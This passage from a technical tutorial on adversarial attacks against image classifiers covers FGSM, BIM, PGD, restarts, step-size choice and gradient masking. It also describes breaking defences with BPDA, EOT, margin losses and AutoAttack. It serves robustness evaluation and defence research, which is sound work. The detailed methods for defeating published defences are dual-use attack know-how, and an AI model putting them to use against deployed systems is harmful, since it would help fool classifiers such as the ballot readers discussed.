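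A perfect search could never do worse with a larger budget, because the larger box contains the smaller one. FGSM does worse here because it must change every pixel value whose derivative isn't zero by the full budget. BIM ends up changing the second pixel value by only a quarter to a half of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that iterated attacks on real images did not always finish at the edge of the box.

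### The least likely class, and a test with a phone camera

FGSM and BIM both push up the loss for the correct class and accept whatever wrong label results. With the thousand classes of ImageNet this often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted variant that aims for the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image,

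$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{k}\; p(k \mid x)$$

and steps down the gradient of the loss for that class:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y_{LL}))\big)$$

The least-likely-class variant keeps the same step size, number of steps and clipping. Its target class is usually unrelated to the real one, so an image of a dog may be classified as an aeroplane. At small ε, it still reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet classifier tested, Inception v3, more than either of the other attacks.

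That ranking held as long as the network received the exact pixel values the attacker had computed. To find out what happens otherwise, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, without taking special care over angle or distance. They used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the photos automatically, then fed the results to the same network. The attacks did not account for the camera.

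They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successfully attacked images that the network labelled correctly again once photographed. An attack counts as successful only if the network labelled the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly. For each attack and each ε, they used 102 random images, and then 102 selected ones on which the digital attack had worked and the network had been at least 80% confident. In the table, ε is in grey levels out of 255.

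| ε | FGSM, random | BIM, random | Least likely, random | FGSM, selected | BIM, selected | Least likely, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% | 14.6% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |

The samples are small, and each attack had its own random draw, so a gap of a few points means little. But in every row, FGSM's changes survived being photographed best and the least-likely-class changes survived worst. At ε = 16 on random images, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class attack. On the photographs the order was reversed, with accuracies of 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%.

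Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks make subtler changes, which depend on fine combinations of pixel values that printing and photography destroy. The images selected for the most confident digital successes give this some support. With FGSM, they survived printing and photography better than the random ones, as one would expect. With BIM and the least-likely-class attack, they mostly survived less well, and the extra confidence may have come from the kind of detail that a camera loses.

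They also tried simple digital edits on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones. Testers who save attacked images as JPEG files before measuring accuracy may therefore measure a much weaker attack than the one they ran.

### Projected gradient descent

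Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approached the attack as an ordinary problem in constrained optimisation: maximise the loss over a permitted set of changes. Projected gradient descent is the standard method for large problems of this kind. As an attack it runs like this:

1. Draw a random change from within the budget, add it to the image, and clip the result to the valid range.
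2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step of size α uphill.
4. If the result lies outside the permitted set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.
6. If the attack failed, start again from another random point, as often as the tester can afford.

For an L∞ budget the update is

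$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The name "projected gradient descent" is a misnomer, because the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues defend it by saying that the attack descends the negative of the loss. Cevher (2024), in the EPFL lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and adds that practitioners prefer repeated FGSM steps to the textbook method, which follows the gradient itself.

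The uphill direction in step 3 depends on the norm. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe each choice as steepest ascent, meaning the step of unit length in that norm that raises the loss fastest. For L∞ this is the sign of the gradient, and for L2 it is the gradient divided by its length, as in the one-step attacks. For L1 it changes only the pixel value with the largest derivative. Haldar and Song also point out that FGSM is the special case with a single step of size ε from the original image.

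Some versions use the raw gradient instead of its sign. The loop in an online guide by Athalye adds α times the gradient and then clips, so the step length depends on the size of the gradient, as in the fast gradient value method. Mądry and colleagues preferred signs because they make α easier to choose. Signs also tend to work better. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) write in *WITCHcraft* that this has puzzled researchers since the first sign-based attacks. They guess that the cruder, jumpier steps help the search escape poor spots where the gradient is small.

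### What projection does to a step

Projecting onto a complicated set can be a hard problem in itself. For the two common budgets it takes one line.

Under an L∞ budget, the nearest permitted point to a change δ is the δ′ that minimises $\sum_i (\delta'_i - \delta_i)^2$ with every $|\delta'_i| \le \varepsilon$. No term of the sum affects any other, so each pixel value can be handled alone, and the closest number to $\delta_i$ in the interval from −ε to ε is $\delta_i$ itself, or else the nearer end:

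$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \min(\varepsilon,\, \max(-\varepsilon,\, \delta_i))$$

This projection is the same as BIM's clipping step. Restricting pixels to their valid range only shortens some of the intervals, so the allowed set is still a box and clipping still finds the nearest point in it.

Under an L2 budget the permitted set really is a ball. The nearest point in it lies on the straight line back to the centre, so the projection shrinks all the entries by the same factor:

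$$\Pi_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

The perturbation δ = (0.3, 0.4) has an L2 norm of 0.5, which exceeds a budget of ε = 0.2. Rescaling it gives (0.12, 0.16), which has the same direction and a length of exactly 0.2. Clipping each component to 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.2), which has a different direction and a length of 0.28, still over the L2 budget. After rescaling, the attacker still has to clip the pixel values to the valid range. This can only move them closer to the original, so the result stays within the budget, although it may no longer be the nearest permitted point.

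Projection can shorten a step but never lengthen it. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) derives this for steps of L2 length $\alpha$ from the standard fact that projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. The current image is already in the set, so projection does not change it, and the projected new image is at most $\alpha$ away from it. The same holds for each pixel value under clipping. After $T$ steps, the image is therefore at most $\alpha T$ from where the attack started.

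In principle, projection could also turn a step that improves the attack's objective into one that worsens it. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) checked how often this happens under an L∞ budget by rejecting every projected step that failed to improve the objective. Such steps were rare, and rejecting them made almost no difference to the success rate.

### Random starts and restarts

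BIM always begins at the original image, so a second run repeats the first. If that path leads to a poor local maximum (a point from which every small move lowers the loss), more steps will not help.

A one-pixel case shows the trap. Let ε = 0.2, let the label flip when the gain exceeds 0.1, and let the gain be

$$\Delta L = \max\big(0.05 - |\delta - 0.05|,\;\; -2\delta - 0.2\big)$$

This function has a low peak of 0.05 at δ = 0.05 and rises to 0.2 at the far face of the box, δ = −0.2, with a valley between them at about δ = −0.067. At δ = 0 the slope points towards the low peak, so BIM with small steps climbs to that peak and fails to flip the label, however long it runs. A search that starts below −0.067 climbs to the far face instead and flips the label. A uniform random start falls in that region one time in three, so the chance that at least one of ten independent starts succeeds is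 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%.

With restarts, a tester counts an attack on an image as successful if any run fools the classifier. Averaging the success rate over several runs is a weaker test. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reported such averages for several vision models. Its follow-up experiment instead used PGD with three random starts per image, and the success rates rose on all four image datasets.

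*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that the benefit of restarts varies between networks and is greatest on those trained to resist attack. On one such MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, and 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained to resist attack, Chiang and colleagues lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.29% by increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100, and to 45.21% with ten runs of 20 steps. The restarts required twice as many gradients as the single 100-step run for about the same result. Restarts made a larger difference for a CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Going to 100 steps without restarts lowered its accuracy only from 57.4%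 to 57.2%, but an outside evaluator who added 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images.

Random noise hardly affects a network's class scores, so random starts that are far apart as images can produce almost identical scores. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that the scores at different uniform starts were an average distance of 0.38 apart on a resistant CIFAR-10 network. They then chose each start by picking a random direction in the space of scores and taking two gradient steps to move the scores that way, which raised the average distance to 6.41. With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 46.06% with uniform starts and 44.45% with the more varied ones.

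An attack's steps can also add variety to its search. Chiang and colleagues gave every pixel value its own random step size in each round, between zero and twice the usual α, and 20 such steps lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 45.92% instead of 47.04%. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) found that an attack mixing the current gradient with earlier directions did almost equally well with five runs of 100 steps and one run of 500.

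### Where BIM and PGD differ

Under an L∞ budget, BIM and PGD use the same step and the same clip. In their original forms, BIM starts at the original image, while PGD starts at a random point in the box around it. This randomness makes restarts useful, since without it every run would be the same. PGD is also the broader term because the method works for any set onto which one can project, while Kurakin and colleagues defined BIM only for L∞.

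Some authors keep to this distinction. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks into interchangeable components, treats the random start as the component that only PGD had, and notes that PGD applies it once, at the beginning. Chiang and colleagues describe PGD as similar to BIM with a random start. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also describes PGD as "typically" having a random start, with a step size usually smaller than ε.

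Many others use the names interchangeably:

- Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, apply the name "PGD-attack" to both kinds of start, and credit it to Kurakin and colleagues as well as to Mądry and colleagues.
- *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) prints an algorithm under the name PGD that starts from a change of zero and clips each entry, which is BIM.
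- *DeepProv* (2025) has PGD start from zero or from a random point.
- An open textbook from eCampusOntario covers the two under the single heading "PGD & BIM".

An attack's name in a results table therefore doesn't identify exactly which attack was run. Reproducing the attack requires the norm, the perturbation limit ε, the step size α, the number of steps, how the starting point was chosen and the number of restarts.

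### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

An attack can move each pixel value by at most $\alpha T$ in $T$ steps, so if $\alpha T$ is too small, it can't use the whole budget. Reaching a face of the box takes a move of ε from the original image, and up to 2ε, the full width of the box, from a random start. In the curved example, five steps of 0.01 reach only (0.05, 0.05), where the gain is 0.08, so the attack fails with most of the budget of 0.2 unused.

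Some published tests give PGD too few steps, or steps too small, to use the full budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which attacks classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data, reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM. Its PGD took ten steps of 0.01, enough to cover 0.10, while the budgets went up to 0.30. PGD grew steadily stronger as α increased, and it overtook FGSM from α = 0.05. The paper recommends setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. With that setting, a pixel value that starts at the original image can reach the edge of its allowed range only if its derivative never changes sign, and one that starts at a random point may be unable to reach the far edge. It is safer to make α times the number of steps somewhat larger than 2ε.

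If α is too large, the attack overshoots. When α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel value to one face of the box or the other, so the attack can only reach corners. In the curved example with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.4, the first step lands on (0.2, 0.2) with a gain of 0.08. The derivative for $\delta_2$ is now negative, so the next step moves $\delta_2$ to −0.2, where the gain is −0.32, and the one after moves it back. The attack alternates between these two points and never flips the label. With α = 0.2, $\delta_2$ alternates between 0.2 and 0, and the gain between 0.08 and 0.20. An attack that returns its last image then fails after an odd number of steps and succeeds after an even number. Keeping the best image found so far, or stopping at the first success as Chiang and colleagues do, prevents later steps from undoing a success.

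The table lists some widely copied settings and a recent one. The second-to-last column shows the total distance the steps can cover, as a multiple of the perturbation budget.

| Study | ε | α | Steps | α × steps | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25ε | Original image |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε | Random |
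| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, for training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε | Random |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, for testing | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε | Random |
| Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε | Random, three restarts |

In the MNIST setting, the steps total 0.4, which is less than the full interval of 0.6 but enough for most pixels after a random start. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the valid range cuts off half of their interval and leaves only 0.3 to cross. The seven-step setting covers 14 of the 16 grey levels between opposite faces, so it falls short only for pixel values that start within two levels of the face opposite the one they need to reach.

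A step of ε/4 for 20 steps is a sensible default today. A pixel value can cross the whole box in eight steps, which leaves twelve for changing direction. Durgule recorded the attack's full path on small networks that classify pictures of clothing and found that the loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets. Most of the benefit comes from the early steps. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% under seven steps of PGD and 3.5% under twenty.

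No fixed step size α is best for every network. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 defended networks with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next). The best setting varied by network, though momentum with steps of ε/4 was most often the best. They also found that the loss soon stops rising with any fixed step size that is not extremely small, so running many steps is poor evidence that an attack is strong.

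Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss and whether the best loss so far has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image it has found. This lets it explore the box with large steps before settling on a peak with small ones, as the curved example needed at step 5. The user chooses only the number of steps, usually 100. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with unhelpful gradients, where PGD with the extreme fixed step of 2ε, which Croce and Hein call an "informed random search", did best.

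### A hundred thousand starts

The loss of a deep network is neither linear nor concave, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to get close to the worst change in the box. To see how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box for a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary networks and networks trained on attacked images.

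For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, with no outliers far above the rest. The end points were scattered, with distances between them close to those between random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Halfway along the straight line between two end points, the loss was lower than at the ends but still well above its value at a random point. The runs had therefore reached many separate local maxima with similar losses.

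Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that relied on that gradient could not have found them. Mądry and colleagues traced the loss from five test images to their attacked versions. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster at first, but PGD always produced a higher loss by the edge of the box.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should therefore withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to modern cryptography, where a system need only be secure against opponents with realistic computing power. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but if 100,000 restarts had found none, other first-order methods would presumably struggle to find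 them too.

The observation is solid, but the inference from it is weaker. All 100,000 runs used the same algorithm with the same kind of step and start, and a method that consistently misses higher losses would also produce consistent results. Tashiro and colleagues' measurement suggests one reason this could happen, since the starts barely differed in the network's scores. Runs with similar losses can also have different outcomes, because when an image is only just classified correctly, a slightly higher loss can mean a wrong label.

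Theory gives limited assurance that PGD finds the strongest attack. Haldar and Song offer a proof that an idealised PGD, with infinitely small steps and a nudge away from saddle points, finds the best attack within the budget. But the proof checks the standard conditions for a constrained maximum, which can hold at a local maximum even if there is a higher one elsewhere in the box.

Later attacks on the networks that Mądry and colleagues released test the conjecture more directly. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 47.04% under the earlier PGD test to 44.75% under Auto-PGD and 44.04% under Croce and Hein's full set of four attacks. For the MNIST network, the lowest accuracy reported earlier, 89.62%, fell to 88.50%, though the most effective attack there uses no gradients. Auto-PGD also reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD on both networks at every number of steps tried, whichever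 step size PGD used. The conjecture is therefore slightly wrong about PGD in its usual form.

With enough computation, PGD comes much closer to matching the strongest attacks. Tashiro and colleagues list a tuned version with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts that reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.51%, half a point above the best result in their comparison. On MNIST, 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts reduced accuracy to 88.21%, against a best of 88.13%. These attacks required 180,000 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST, while PGD from better starting points reached 44.45% on CIFAR-10 with 400.

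A single run of PGD therefore overstates robust accuracy by two or three percentage points on the CIFAR-10 network and by nearly five on the MNIST one. Errors of that size can reverse the ranking of two defences with similar scores. The restart experiment covered only two simple image datasets and networks with informative gradients. PGD has overstated the robust accuracy of other defences by tens of points, because they made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

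## When gradient attacks fail and how they are repaired

A classifier that withstands PGD may have no adversarial examples within the budget, or the attack may have missed them, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the model's gradients do not help an attack find them. Masking gives little protection, since an attacker can switch to another loss, approximate the gradient or do without gradients. Attacks also fail when the tester picks a poor step size or stops too soon.

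### Gradients that vanish when a model is confident

PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein write the input gradient of that loss as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where the $z$'s are the class scores and the $p$'s the probabilities. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999, the factor in front of that class's gradient is 0.999999 − 1, or minus one millionth. The factors for all the other classes add up to only one millionth, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

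When the gradient is tiny, an attack that follows its raw value hardly changes the image. The usual L∞ attack would still work with perfect precision, because it uses only the sign of each derivative. But 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a small enough derivative becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves any pixel with a zero derivative unchanged.

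In the three-pixel harbour classifier, for example, multiplying both score formulas by 20 or 200 changes no label on any picture, so the classifier stays exactly as easy to fool. The last column uses a margin-based loss instead of cross-entropy.

| Scores multiplied by | Margin | 1 − p | Cross-entropy gradient, pixels 1 and 2 | Margin-loss gradient, pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.33 | −9.9, +6.6 | −30, +20 |
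| 20 | 14 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.0005, +0.0003 | −600, +400 |
| 200 | 140 | 2 × 10⁻⁶¹, rounded to 0 | 0, 0 | −6,000, +4,000 |

In the last row, a cross-entropy attack that starts at the original image cannot take a step, whatever the budget. But darkening the first pixel by 8 grey levels and brightening the second by 6 changes the classifier's label from "harbour" to "farmland".

The margin-based loss leaves softmax out:

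$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed. It is often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in their attacks. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin-loss gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss therefore removes the factor that vanishes as p approaches 1.

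Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD on a margin-type loss lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Gradients can also vanish in networks without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one picture of a mark, a ResNet-20 computed a score of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "non-mark". Rounding turned the wrong class's probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ into zero, which made the gradient zero too. For a similar-looking mark, the scores were 18.516 and −18.059, so the wrong class's probability was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the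 gradient was usable.

The table gives this network's accuracy under Auto-PGD on 1,000 pictures that it had first classified correctly, for two versions of the training data.

| ε | Clear marks only, cross-entropy | Clear marks only, margin loss | Ambiguous marks added, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks added, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
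| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

Attacks that use cross-entropy loss give misleading results for both networks. The network trained only on clear marks appears invulnerable even when the attacker can set every pixel to any value, and the network trained on both clear and ambiguous marks appears to become more robust when ε grows from 4/255 to 16/255. A random start does not reliably fix the problem, because zero gradients are so common here that the attack can reach another one after its first step.

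Even without rounding errors, a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean a stronger attack, so cross-entropy is not a "consistent" loss as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define the term in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Suppose one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and two wrong classes 0.275 each, while another gives the correct class 0.49 and the wrong ones 0.50 and 0.01. The cross-entropy is 0.80 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so maximising it perfectly would select the first change, which leaves the label correct. Maximising the margin loss would select the second, which causes a misclassification.

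Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{margin}}}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_3$ are those two scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8, and it remains −3/8 if the network multiplies all its scores by 100. The denominator also changes which images the attack favours, namely those on which the top two scores are close and the third is far below. It needs at least three classes, so the ballot experiments drop it and keep the plain margin.

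Averaged over 43 defended networks, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. But on individual networks, the plain margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

### Layers that break the chain rule

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. The papers all claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee of it. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking that results from how the defence works, which Athalye et al. call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly. They could not lower the accuracy claimed for the other two, both of which train the network on attacked images.

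One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel therefore usually has no effect on the encoding, and the derivative is zero except where the encoding jumps from one level to the next, where it doesn't exist. The network still has adversarial examples, but an attacker can't find them by backpropagating through the encoding.

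Athalye and his co-authors repaired the attack with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the image forward through the real defence, jumps included.
2. On the backward pass, replace the derivative of the awkward layer with that of a smooth function whose output is similar.
3. Take an ordinary PGD step with the resulting gradient, and repeat.

The substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps. Using the smooth function for the forward pass as well as the backward pass works much less well, or not at all. If a defence cleans the image before classification, such as by JPEG compression, the cleaned image resembles the original, so the attacker can treat the derivative of the cleaning step as 1.

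The designers of thermometer encoding measured 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under their own attack, but BPDA reduced it to 0%. Adding adversarial training raised the claimed accuracy to 80%, which BPDA cut to 30%. That is below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry's adversarially trained network without the encoding. The combined defence had trained against the weaker attack, so it learned to resist that attack's perturbations rather than BPDA's.

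Random layers cause a different problem. Stochastic activation pruning, another of the seven, randomly switches off some units each time the network runs, so a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x,y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L_{r_j}(x,y)$$

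With ten draws per step, accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031. The designers had tested the defence only with single-step attacks. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8% because the attack had adapted to those patterns. An attack that drew from the full range of patterns lowered accuracy to 0%.

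Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying the image. PixelDefend cleans the image with a generative model, and backpropagating through that process is impractical. BPDA avoids that backpropagation, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. It only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the nearest one its generator can produce, and succeeded 45% of the time.

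Newer kinds of defence still show these failures. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct the picture before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks using gradients computed through the compression step, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and under attacks that used no gradients. Another compression model, tuned to produce realistic images, kept most of its accuracy, so in that case compression did more than hide gradients. Other defences clean images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found that the software for these defences computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, and they wrote a corrected version called DiffBreak.

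### Momentum and a self-adjusting step

Even with a useful gradient, PGD can stall because of a badly set step size, or because too few steps or restarts leave it at a poor local maximum. Restarts change where the attack begins, and momentum changes the path it takes. Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) in 2018. It keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

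$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the L1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the total, and μ, usually 1, sets how much of the old total carries into the next round. Suppose one pixel's scaled derivatives in three successive rounds are +0.5, +0.4 and −0.2. BIM would move the pixel up twice and then down. With μ = 1, the totals are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times and can cross a small dip in the loss. Durgule credits momentum with steadying the direction of the attack, and Wan and Yang (2026) mention in *VoteAlign* that Dong's group used momentum to improve transfer between models.

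Momentum accumulates gradients across steps, so it can't help when they are all exactly zero. In the ballot experiments, a momentum attack on cross-entropy failed to reduce ResNet-20's accuracy to zero even at ε = 255/255, as did FGSM and PGD.

Auto-PGD carries over part of its last movement instead of a total of past gradients. It first computes an ordinary projected step, $u_t$, and then blends it with the previous move:

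$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(u_t - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

The checkpoints at which the attack may halve its step size get closer together as it proceeds. In a 100-step run, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the second checkpoint, for example, the attack halves the step size if no more than 14 of the last 19 steps raised the loss. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 grey levels, and three halvings bring it down to 2, which many testers use as a fixed step size.

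### Four attacks in place of one

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released with Auto-PGD, combines four attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason:

- **APGD-CE** is untargeted Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
- **APGD-DLR** in its targeted form aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, for 100 steps each.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target. It also tries nine targets.
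- **Square Attack** changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four defences that each defeat at least one of the attacks. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the first two defences and 0.031, nearly the same, for the others.

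| Defence | No attack | Originally reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Control of level sets | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
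| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The last defence keeps only the *k* largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image change the scores abruptly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, its designers meant it to mask gradients. FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did best. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone reduced the accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

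Croce and Hein ran the same suite on 49 networks from recent papers, without tuning it for any of them. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, and the two results differed by 0.03 points.

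Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test in 2020, and Tramèr's group explained, also in 2020, why it could only be a minimum. The group chose 13 published defences, nearly all of which their designers had tested with adaptive attacks, which are built against a specific defence. Under better attacks, all 13 were less accurate than their papers claimed. These attacks used known techniques and were usually simpler than the original ones, but no single attack worked against every defence. Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

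*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. It also tested whether attacks could be automated, by asking language-model agents to read a defence's paper and code and write an attack. With the models of early 2025, the best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations, and another broke 75% of 24 simplified ones. Messy research code was a large obstacle for those models.

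### Five attack settings at one budget

Wan and Yang's 2026 study shows how testers now combine these tools. They attacked CLIP, a model that labels pictures by matching them to text, on ImageNet pictures with an L∞ budget of 3/255. They used PGD with 40 and 100 steps, APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and standard AutoAttack. Their aim was to detect attacked images, so the table gives the share of successful attacks that three detectors flagged, not CLIP's accuracy. Each detector kept one threshold for all five attack settings.

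| Detector | PGD-40 | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 76.55% | 93.64% | 98.79% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | 95.56% | 98.76% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

TTP missed two in five of the APGD-DLR images, but it would have looked almost perfect if tested only with PGD and AutoAttack. AutoAttack's public code runs APGD-CE first and gives the later attacks only the images the classifier still gets right, so most of its successful images probably came from APGD-CE. This order does not affect a classifier's robust accuracy, but it matters a great deal when testing a detector, which has to recognise each kind of perturbation.

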